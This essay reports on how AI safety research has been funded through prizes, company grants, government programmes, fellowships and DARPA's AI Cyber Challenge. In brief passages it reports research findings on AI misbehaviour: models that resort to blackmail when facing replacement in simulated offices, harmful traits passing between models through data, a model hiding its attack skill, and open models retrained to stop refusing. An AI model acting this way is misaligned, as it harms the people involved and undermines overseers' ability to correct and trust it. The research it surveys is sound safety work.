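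Ten days after the bankruptcy, Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, promised a replacement for the Future Fund's contest. The money came from the fortune of Moskovitz and Tuna, whose foundation, Good Ventures, lists the $225,000 among its grants. Work published since the Future Fund's announcement was eligible. Open Philanthropy (2023) hoped its much smaller prizes would encourage people to share essays they had started for the Future Fund.

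Open Philanthropy's contest kept two of the Future Fund's questions, one on whether AGI would arrive by 2043 and one on the danger of losing control of it. Open Philanthropy employees judged the essays, and it kept their names secret so that contestants would not tailor their essays to one judge's beliefs. The judges' own estimates ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. They gave two-thirds of the weight to whether an essay changed their beliefs and one-third to whether it clarified the concepts. An essay could therefore do well without changing any judge's central estimate, which partly answered the objection to the Future Fund's thresholds.

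Critics asked for outside judges, arguing that the staff shared an unusual set of views and that like-minded groups tend to reinforce their own opinions. The organisers also worried about groupthink and had considered outside judges, but decided against them because the contest was meant to inform Open Philanthropy's own thinking, which they said its staff were best placed to assess. This is a good reason if the prize is a way to buy advice, but it is less convincing if other researchers treat the winners as the best work on the subject, because a good argument that the staff failed to understand would lose.

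Entrants could also pass some of their financial risk to investors by selling them a share of any winnings through *AI Worldviews*, a page on the charity funding website Manifund. An entrant who sold 10% would get some money immediately but owe the investor $5,000 after winning a $50,000 first prize.

Open Philanthropy's contest drew 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023) announced six winners, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. At least four of the six argued that AI would come later or be less dangerous than many people in the field believed. One of the top essays, by Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, argued from interest rates. If investors expected AI to make everyone rich or kill everyone within 30 years, they would have less reason to save, and long-term interest rates should be high, but they were low. The judges did not simply reward people for agreeing with them,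 though all six essays answered the questions that Open Philanthropy had set.

Schukraft thought the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's views came from outside the contest. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and AI experts tried to persuade each other about the chance of human extinction. The superforecasters put the risk from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $75,000 in recognition, more than any essay won. Open Philanthropy had not paid for the tournament and would have received this criticism without offering a prize.

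It is also unclear whether the essays changed anyone's mind. A reader of *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* asked whether any entry had changed a judge's estimate, and the announcement reported no such changes. Schukraft warned researchers not to treat the winning essays as a list of the best topics, and said that other judges might reasonably have picked different winners. A sponsor that worries about steering a field can easily issue such a warning, but students looking for a topic may give more weight to who won $50,000.

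### Prizes and the AI safety community

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues see these contests as part of how the AI safety community grew. They argue that several overlapping groups had merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many members came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Others came through longtermism, the view that protecting people in the distant future is a moral priority.

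The study is an ethnography, a description of a group's culture based on observing what its members do and write. Ahmed and colleagues examined four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce one another and that members who move into companies, universities and policy organisations take the community's ideas with them. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they did the research, they also began a second study of the daily work of alignment researchers.

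The Future Fund's contest fits their account well. In its announcement, the fund recommended reports from the same circle of researchers, encouraged entrants to post on three of the community's forums, and said the winner would probably have written an essay that got a lot of positive attention there. An economist who had never heard of these forums could enter, but would first have to learn the community's vocabulary. The Inverse Scaling Prize fits less well, because its organisers tested entries on models, and the results did not depend on who had submitted the entries.

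Ahmed and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study cannot establish how many people joined the field because of a prize. It is better evidence of how the contests worked than of how much effect they had. Later writers have still built on it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses it to describe the culture behind much current research and policy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research (2026)* takes up its concern about intellectual monoculture and proposes rules, such as publishing research materials, that would let outsiders check the community's claims.

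The safety community said little in direct reply to the paper. When someone posted its introduction on a forum popular with safety researchers, the few comments were about its long paragraphs and the difficulty of finding its main point. But people close to the field have made criticisms like the paper's. Transformer reports that funders and researchers often live and work in the same few buildings. It also quotes Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blaming Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers for what he considers a misguided surge of interest in models' inner workings. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which evidently tolerates some criticism from people it pays.

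### Competition with AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms such as discrimination and wrongful arrests, have often complained that money and attention go to speculative dangers instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes this dispute as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding. It identifies four ways the two sides deal with it: attacking each other, refusing to engage, working separately under a show of unity, and the approach it recommends, looking for shared problems while being open about disagreements.

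Researchers compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers to look for shared problems. The ethics papers dealt more with injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more with preventing future ones. But concerns about transparency, reproducibility, and weak regulation appeared in both. A prize for better ways to test a company's claims about its model could therefore help both fields.

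Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not track funding, so their comparison cannot show whether safety donors took money away from ethics. They also collected the two sets of papers differently, drawing the ethics papers from two academic conferences and most of the safety papers from the websites of selected researchers and organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

If they had not funded AI safety, Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz would probably have given more to other causes they supported, such as preventing pandemics, and not to research on biased hiring software. AI safety more plausibly competed with that research for students and public attention than for money. A computer science student can choose only one thesis topic, and in 2022 a student interested in AI's dangers could find several generous prizes for writing about loss of control.

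### The case for more safety prizes

Interest in prizes revived in 2026 as new donors looked for ways to fund safety research. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that paying for results makes sense when nobody can predict who will succeed, when judges can easily verify a solution, and when publicity would attract more effort. Judges could verify entries to the Inverse Scaling Prize much more easily than entries to the worldview contests.

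Oscar Delaney's favourite candidate is technology for verifying how people use AI chips, such as a device that stops a data centre from training new models but lets it run existing ones. A sponsor could specify what the device must do and promise to buy a set number. He is more doubtful about a technical prize for solving alignment, because nobody can yet describe the solution in enough detail. A sponsor could instead offer billions of dollars and let a varied panel of researchers decide whether someone had succeeded, but he thinks a single prize at the end would not reward the many smaller advances along the way.

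Delaney also sees a financial advantage for donors whose investments are growing quickly. A donor who expects to double their money could promise a prize now and pay it later out of the gains. A reader replied that this helps only if the donor expects higher returns than the researcher. If both can double their money in a year, a researcher would value £2 million next year no more than £1 million today. Delaney also accepts that some researchers could not afford to work for a distant prize. He suggests combining prizes with grants, and using a fund with very little risk of bankruptcy.

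Delaney acknowledges that a prize could draw people away from more important work, reward entries that satisfy the rules but not their purpose, and discourage teams from sharing early results. Smaller prizes for partial results would reduce the last problem if winners had to publish those results.

Austin Chen, who co-founded Manifund, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Delaney posts as OscarD (2026). Chen supports more experiments with prizes but has become more doubtful about essay prizes since the Future Fund's time. He thinks sponsors put too much weight on large sums and too little on finding entrants, making it easy to enter, and giving quick feedback. As evidence, he says a popular blog's book review contest is very good at finding talented writers, while Open Philanthropy's contests for essays on new causes and criticism disappointed him despite their large prizes.

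One reader who commented on the Future Fund's plans judged those contests less harshly, saying that half the winners of Open Philanthropy's contest on new causes had attracted almost no attention on the forum beforehand. Open Philanthropy found them because it had committed to reading every entry.

Chen would also like a "Nobel prize for ai safety", with a trusted panel choosing the best research and policy work each year. He expects prestige to matter more than the money, though another commenter thought money could help a new award gain prestige. Because Chen's proposal is for a recognition prize, sponsors would not have to describe the solution in advance.

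## AI companies as funders of outside safety research, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have paid for outside safety research mainly through grants and fellowships and seldom through the prizes that Delaney and Chen favour. The companies have a stake in the results because the research concerns products like their own. How much that stake matters depends partly on who chooses the recipients and how the recipients can spend the money.

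### OpenAI's Superalignment grants

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. That December the company and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million to outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* lists grants of $100,000 to $2 million for university groups, non-profits and individuals, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 for graduate students, half for living costs and half for computing and research. A comment on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* put Schmidt's share at half or more, so OpenAI may have paid for no more than half of its own programme.

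The grants were for a problem with the usual way of training chatbots. People judge a model's answers, and training makes the kind they approve of more likely. But if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, nobody can reliably judge whether the code is safe to run. OpenAI named three main lines of research on this problem:

- Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check the work of other AI. For example, one model might look for bugs in another's code and explain them to a human reviewer.
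- Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI suggested that it might lead to a lie detector for AI.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation is about what a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, as a superhuman model would have to if people trained it.

Collin Burns and other members of the team published their first weak-to-strong experiments at the same time. They had no superhuman model to practise on, so they replaced the human supervisor with a small model about as capable as GPT-2, from 2019. The small model answered a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the team trained GPT-4 on its answers. They then calculated how much of the gap between the two models GPT-4 had recovered:

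share recovered = (GPT-4 trained on the small model's answers − small model) ÷ (GPT-4 trained on correct answers − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and GPT-4 gets 90% after training on correct answers but 80% after training on the small model's answers. GPT-4 has then recovered 20 of the 30 points, or two-thirds of the gap. A result of zero would mean GPT-4 did no better than the small model. On ordinary language tasks, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 once the team encouraged it to be confident when it disagreed with the small model. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train their products.

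OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50, according to Clayton in *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next-Generation AI Systems*. If it gave out the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000. Yu Meng at the University of Virginia received that amount to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent labels, and whether AI can produce training data as good as people's. Chien-Ju Ho at Washington University in St. Louis received $133,000 to study when weak human supervision can improve a strong model. WashU's *OpenAI awards grant to improve machine learning models* compares this to chess, in which a weak player may learn more from someone slightly better than from a champion. Both projects closely match OpenAI's list, but other people who train models also have to deal with unreliable labels.

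If each proposal took a week to write, the 2,650 unsuccessful ones took about 50 years of researchers' time. Even the rejected applicants may have moved towards OpenAI's topics, as in Mancuso and Broström's Swedish study.

### After OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, three months after the deadline for applications. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), the company then closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Leike moved to Anthropic and endorses its fellowships for outside researchers.

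The grants continued after the team ended. In November 2024, the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024) announced an OpenAI grant for interpretability research, built around the plans of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff. He later co-wrote *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), which identified directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to habits of reasoning. Adding or subtracting a direction could make a model more or less likely to reconsider an earlier step. The research used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which anyone can download, so it did not depend on access to OpenAI's systems.

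Some of the money also reached people working on policy. One of the many contributors to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledged a Superalignment grant. Grantees could apparently continue without the team, but they had lost the people at OpenAI who wrote the call for proposals and were most likely to use their results.

Research on weak-to-strong generalisation also continued. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least four papers on learning from weak supervision that appeared at a single 2025 conference. The grants do not explain all of this work, because OpenAI had also published an interesting experiment that other researchers could repeat with smaller models. At least one grant on the topic came from a programme funded by Open Philanthropy rather than by AI companies. FAR AI, the non-profit that helped run the Inverse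 Scaling Prize, lists the funded project on its *Grantmaking* page, a Berkeley study that uses weak-to-strong generalisation to explain the moves of superhuman chess and Go programs.

### The AI Safety Fund

In October 2023, two months before OpenAI's grants, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started a joint AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. The four companies are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They and four philanthropic partners committed over $10 million to the fund. The partners were Schmidt, the McGovern and Packard foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

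The fund focused mainly on ways to test models for dangerous abilities, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The companies had a political reason to pay for this work, because earlier that year they had promised the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* described the fund as an important part of keeping that promise.

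The companies initially left the fund's administration to the Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, but kept an advisory role. The fund's advisory committee included independent experts, experienced grantmakers, and experts from AI companies. The institute also promised to draw on the expertise of the Frontier Model Forum's members (*Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund*, 2023).

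For its first round, in April 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited particular researchers instead of holding an open competition. It promised to publish the results. It paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Researchers can study deployed models without special permission, but the restriction excluded models still awaiting release, whose launch a worrying result could have delayed.

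In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum began to manage the fund itself. That December, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who shared more than $5 million. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, got money to build monitors that look for scheming by AI agents. The California Institute of Technology would work on detecting dangerous proteins that imitate natural ones, and Morgan State University would compare how well people do cybersecurity tasks with and without AI tools. About half the project titles concerned biological or cyber threats, which had been among the subjects of the calls for proposals, and none concerned the conduct of the companies paying for the research.

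The fund lost its clearest protection against sponsor influence when the Forum took over from an outside administrator. The Forum's staff work for an organisation that the sponsors founded, so they are less free than an outside administrator to approve a project that a sponsor dislikes. There is no sign that the Forum has used its position to reject critics. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the Forum will spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address "urgent bottlenecks", which leaves it to decide what counts as urgent.

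### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, chose the projects for the largest of these programmes, the Alignment Project. The institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud computing business, Schmidt's foundation and public bodies in Britain and Canada. OpenAI, Microsoft and several others joined later, bringing the total to £27 million, or about $36 million.

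The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, staff assessed every application, partly for relevance and feasibility, and shortlisted 101. They helped the shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The 60 winners received an average of about £450,000.

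The projects covered a much wider range of subjects than OpenAI's 2023 list. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget about its users. This new subject is close to their earlier work because they could apply methods they already knew.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Training can end in many solutions, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will reach. Their optimiser should reach each kind of solution with a known probability, which might let developers steer training towards safer ones. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and models better. If it does, AI companies will have a commercial use for the results whether or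 not safety improves.

A third grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The UK AI Security Institute also lists Bengio as an adviser to the funding project, along with Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers' job is to guide the general direction of the research, while the project's reviewers and board judged proposals. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, but they mean that having a government run a fund does not remove every conflict of interest.

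OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), which was a fifth of the fund's total and enough for 12 average projects. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process but allowed the fund to support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is easy to believe because OpenAI joined after the applications had come in. The company also said that outsiders should pursue ideas that might not fit any one laboratory's plans, in case today's main methods stop working, and gave examples from cryptography, game theory and the theory of computation.

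OpenAI could still have some indirect influence, because the Institute's staff need early access to companies' models for their own testing and so have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies. But the Institute does not sell AI, and the fund could continue if a disappointed company withdrew, because governments and foundations also contribute to it.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in early 2026, it said applications for another round would open that summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though the Institute expects to offer other academic grants. A researcher who changed topic to get one of the 60 grants may have to seek the next one from AI companies.

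### Credits for research on open models

On 24 August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for customising AI models. The credits were for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The company had recently released two such models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

A company can train an open model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who downloads it can train it further until it stops refusing. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) asked for safeguards that survive this tampering, and for estimates of the harm a model could do if a determined attacker removed them. It also asked for ways to filter dangerous material out of training data, and for studies of why narrow training can cause bad behaviour on unrelated tasks.

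In another proposed experiment, on computer security, researchers would train a model to find and fix software flaws, then measure how much it had improved at both defence and attack. If its success rate rose from 40% to 60% at fixing flaws and from 30% to 35% at exploiting them, defenders would have gained more than attackers. But the model might have learned to hide its skill at attack, so the researchers would also have to train it as an attacker would and see whether the defenders' advantage disappeared.

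These questions suit a company that wants to keep releasing open models, but Thinking Machines said that negative results would also be useful, including proofs that a lasting safeguard is impossible. Such a proof would be a strong argument against releasing the most capable models openly. The company also said its list was incomplete and invited other safety projects.

Paying in credits restricts researchers more than the choice of topics does. If the credits run out halfway through a project, moving to another service may mean rewriting code and repeating experiments. The credits save money for researchers who would have paid for the service anyway and let others try it for free.

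Researchers can accept a company's credits and still ask awkward questions. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined how much freedom people and models have in judging which answers are better or safer, and warned that they may use it arbitrarily. OpenAI supplied credits that made the experiments possible. The acknowledgements also list an Apple fellowship, European and Flemish public money, and a National Science Foundation grant whose number begins with FAI, the abbreviation for the fairness programme that Amazon co-funded. With so many sponsors, it would be very difficult to trace the choice of question to any one of them.

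### OpenAI's grants to think tanks

A week before the Thinking Machines offer, OpenAI announced grants for 14 policy projects, worth $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits. The cash averages about $71,000 per project. More than 400 people and organisations had applied. Chalfant (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the winners ranged across the political spectrum, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute to the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute.

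OpenAI had published its own policy proposals that April in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The application form, OpenAI's *Industrial Policy Grants* (2026), required applicants to name one of these proposals for their project to "develop, evaluate, or challenge". Applicants were therefore free to disagree with the company, but a think tank that wanted to study a question the document had left out would have struggled to complete the form. This is close to Benkler's complaint about Amazon and the National Science Foundation, except that OpenAI also chose the winners.

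OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes nine projects on the economy and five on society's resilience. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes. The Tax Foundation will examine how governments could raise money if income shifts from wages to profits. Its research could lead to higher taxes on companies like OpenAI. The Abundance Institute will compare how American states can supply more electricity as data centres increase demand. This could help local residents as well as OpenAI, which needs the electricity.

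Of the 14 projects, the Institute for Security and Technology's most closely addresses the dangers that worry safety researchers. It will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself without human control, and set out when companies and governments should respond together. All the projects last six months and will report in 2027, so it is too early to know whether any will challenge OpenAI's proposals in a way the company dislikes.

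### Fellowships and jobs

Anthropic planned its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. It was aimed mainly at mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. The fellowship now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites an estimate that the programme accepted about 1.6% of over 2,000 applicants, compared with 3% to 10% at other selective full-time programmes.

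Fellows receive $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The computing budget of about $15,000 a month brings the total to roughly $125,000 per fellow. If all 200 fellows had been funded on these terms, the program would have cost about $25 million, more than twice the size of the AI Safety Fund.

Over 65% of fellows have published work from their time in the programme, and several papers report findings unwelcome to AI companies, including Anthropic. In one project, fellows placed 16 models from different companies in simulated offices where the models could read confidential messages and send emails. When the models faced replacement or a conflict between goals, some from every company did harmful things, including blackmail. In another project, a model trained to love owls generated lists of numbers, and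 a second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers filtered the data, but only when both models started from the same base model.

Other projects helped Anthropic directly. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) after seeing only a few examples of each. Anthropic made this method a key part of the protections on its more capable models. Other fellows released tools that outside researchers can use to trace the steps inside open models. These projects are good examples of acceleration because they also benefit people outside the company.

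According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows mostly use open models and publicly available services, so other researchers should be able to repeat much of their work. Fellows have limited independence in choosing what to study, because their mentors propose the projects and the programme is for questions that fit Anthropic's priorities.

The programme also works as a long job interview. If Anthropic's figure of over 35% holds for all 200 fellows, more than 70 have joined the company full-time. Many others went into safety work elsewhere, and some who joined Anthropic would probably have sought a job at an AI company anyway. Hiring them may improve safety at Anthropic, where they can work on unreleased models, but it also leaves fewer experienced people outside the company to check its claims.

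OpenAI announced a similar fellowship on 6 April 2026, hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation into its treatment of safety. The first fellows started on 14 September and will finish on 5 February 2027. OpenAI (2026) asked for research on subjects including safety evaluation, robustness, privacy and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial piece of work, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* (Particle.news, 2026) reports that the weekly pay and monthly computing budget are the same as in Anthropic's fellowship.

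OpenAI gives fellows credits for its models but no access to its internal systems. Fellows can therefore test what any customer can use, but cannot check how the company trained a model or what its staff knew before releasing it. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*, noted that OpenAI had not explained how it would use fellows' findings in product decisions. A fellow may find and publish a serious fault but have no say in whether OpenAI fixes it. The fellowship may still produce good research, but this makes it a poor replacement for the safety teams that OpenAI closed.

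An independent programme can offer mentors from the same companies while depending less on any one of them. MATS, a non-profit that trains safety researchers, has mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and smaller organisations. Its *OpenAI Safety Team* page lists concentration of power as a possible subject, though OpenAI did not name that subject in its own call. But *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) offered only $5,000 a month for ten weeks, while Anthropic's rate comes to nearly $17,000 a month. Free housing and meals at MATS narrow the difference, but a mid-career engineer with a family would find Anthropic's offer much easier to accept.

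### Which topics the funders named

The main terms of the seven programmes are:

| Programme and start | Sum | Form | Who selects | Main topics | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | Over $10 million | Cash | Meridian Institute, then the Forum | Dangerous abilities, red teaming, biological and cyber threats | Public results promised |
| Superalignment grants, December 2023 | $10 million | Cash | OpenAI | Weak-to-strong generalisation, interpretability, oversight | No condition in the announcement |
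| Anthropic fellowship, March 2025 | About $125,000 per fellow | Pay and computing | Anthropic | Oversight, robustness, interpretability, security, model welfare | Public output expected |
| Alignment Project, July 2025 | Over £27 million | Cash, with optional credits | UK AI Security Institute | Alignment, through fields from mathematics to economics | No condition in the announcement |
| OpenAI fellowship, April 2026 | About $3,850 a week per fellow, plus computing | Pay and credits | OpenAI | Evaluation, robustness, privacy, oversight, misuse | Paper, benchmark or dataset expected |
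| OpenAI policy grants, August 2026 | $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits | Cash and credits | OpenAI | Jobs, taxes, benefits, resilience | Results due in 2027 |
| Thinking Machines grants, August 2026 | Up to $50,000 each | Credits | Thinking Machines | Tampering, dangerous data, misuse, risk estimates | Negative results welcome |

The companies' funding calls repeatedly covered testing models, making them harder to misuse and overseeing what they do. Interpretability was also a common subject, although Thinking Machines put more weight on what happens when people retrain a model. These subjects were popular in safety research before the companies began funding them, so the calls probably reinforced the field's interests more than they created them.

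No call listed ways to slow AI development, companies' legal liability for harm, or whether companies keep their safety promises as topics. The Institute for Security and Technology's work on uncontrolled self-improvement comes closest to the first topic, because its warning signs might lead governments to intervene. Most calls were for technical research, where a question about liability would look out of place. Such questions would have suited the policy grants, but OpenAI's requirement that projects start from its own document made them less likely.

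The pattern partly resembles the "industrial distraction" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in research on social media. Coca-Cola's money for exercise research drew attention away from its drinks, whereas AI companies are paying people to find faults in AI models. But their programmes favour questions about how to build powerful AI safely over whether to build it yet, or who should pay if it causes harm. People who think safety research can keep up with AI will see little wrong with this, while those who think development has to slow down will see money and talent going to research that may make it easier to continue.

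### Small sums for the companies

The programmes with known totals, plus the estimate for Anthropic's fellows, come to roughly $80 million, a large share of it from governments and philanthropists. The Information reported that OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, OpenAI would spend the equivalent of its $7.5 million for the Alignment Project in about five hours, and the full $80 million in just over two days.

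Most of that research budget goes on making models more capable, and much of the rest would be useless to a small university group. A fairer comparison would be with the companies' in-house spending on safety, but that is harder to establish. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to this work, which suggests how large it thought the task was. The $10 million it offered with Schmidt was tiny by comparison. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, now has much more to give. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) repeats a commitment to invest at least $1 billion within a year, though this will fund medicine and economic programmes as well as work on AI's risks.

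A $200,000 grant can pay for a doctoral student for several years, and success rates in two of the programmes are below 2%, so applicants have good reason to write what they think the funder wants. A company can therefore influence many researchers' choices for less than it spends on computing in a day.

### Which safeguards protect independence

Outside selection is the strongest protection for independent research in these programmes. OpenAI gave up the chance to favour projects it liked when it funded ones that a British government body had already vetted. It chose the think tanks itself, however, so researchers had only its assurance that critics were welcome. Outside selection also adds little expense for a sponsor that wants independent work, because somebody has to read the proposals anyway.

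Pooling money helps less if all the sponsors want the same thing. Among the AI Safety Fund's sponsors, Google might have welcomed research on a weakness in OpenAI's models, and vice versa. But all four companies would have reason to dislike a project that called for a pause in training large models. The Alignment Project's mix of governments, foundations and companies offers better protection, at least where their interests differ.

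A funder's promise not to interfere with publication is necessary, but it covers only the last stage of research. Meta provided travel grants and organised the workshop that led to *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024). The researchers stated that the company "had no editorial input", and there is no reason to doubt them. Their paper argued for responsible release of open models, which was also Meta's strategy at the time. Meta could support an argument it favoured by bringing together people interested in open AI, without editing the paper.

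Expecting fellows to publish is useful for similar reasons, and Anthropic's record shows that embarrassing results do appear. A clear contractual right to publish over the company's objections would be more reassuring, since the hard case is a result that threatens a product about to go on sale. A third or more of fellows get a job, though, and those hoping for one might still hesitate to use that right.

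Credits limit independence in a more practical way, and sponsors could easily reduce the problem by letting researchers spend them with any provider or exchange some for cash. The problem of sponsors hiring their fellows is harder to fix, because a ban would also keep good safety researchers away from the systems that most need their attention. A sponsor could instead pay for some fellows to spend another year at a university or an independent testing group, so that those who wanted to stay outside the company would have somewhere to go after their four months.

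## Contests in code security, reasoning and mathematics, 2023 to 2026

AI companies also give credits to contests that other organisations design and pay for. The largest example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. DARPA, which ran the driverless car races, organised it with ARPA-H, a US agency for health research. Teams had to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help.

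### The AI Cyber Challenge

Seven of the 42 teams that entered reached the final, and DARPA (2024) awarded each finalist $2 million. The money paid for another year of work, so the contest was partly a grant scheme, like the last of the car races. In August 2025, Team Atlanta, which included researchers from Georgia Tech and Samsung, came first and won another $4 million. The security companies Trail of Bits and Theori came second and third, winning $3 million and $1.5 million.

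Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 a team, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Together, the credits were worth less than 5% of the $22.5 million that DARPA awarded in the two rounds. In return, skilled security researchers built tools around the companies' models.

In the final, the systems ran for about 143 hours on widely used open-source programs, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers wrote most of these flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that a language model could not just reproduce a memorised answer.

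The organisers based the scoring on how much of a programmer's time each result would save. Proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points and a working repair up to 6. Last-minute submissions earned half as many. Correctly grouping findings about the same flaw could add 7 points, while a wrong grouping could cost 7. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy. If only 40% of a team's submissions on a program were right, it lost 13% of its score for that program. This scoring is much closer to what a user wants than the single error figure used in the Netflix Prize.

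The organisers also corrected a rule that had hurt systems good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. In the semifinal, a team had to prove that a flaw existed before it could get credit for repairing it. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's proofs.

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and offered repairs for 11. Part of the improvement came from the companies' models, which had also got better in the year between the rounds.

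DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task, but its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful proof, repair, assessment or grouping as a task. Running the systems in the final cost $359,000 in computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each planted flaw that at least one of them found. That overstates what a user would pay per flaw, since seven teams were searching for the same flaws and a user would run only one or two systems.

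Before the contest it launched in 2023, DARPA had held a similar one, the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016. Mayhem, a system built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won (DARPA, 2016). That contest used programs written for a special operating system, whereas the new one used real software and language models. Shellphish, a group of academic hackers that came third in 2016, was also a finalist in the new contest.

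AI companies were also working on the problem. In 2024 Google researchers used a language model to find a flaw in the database program SQLite. They chose SQLite because Team Atlanta had found a flaw there at the semifinal, so the contest influenced at least one company's choice of target. DARPA probably sped up work that would have happened anyway. Its clearest contribution was a public set of tools, which a company that built them for itself would have had little reason to give away.

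Four teams released their code on the day of the results, and the other three followed. The code was hard for others to use because each team had built its system around its own computers and accounts. Georgia Tech researchers created OSS-CRS, a common framework for running the systems and combining their parts. OSS-CRS joined the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, in April 2026 (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). The foundation also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system. By February 2026, the winning teams had found real flaws in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a printing system, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

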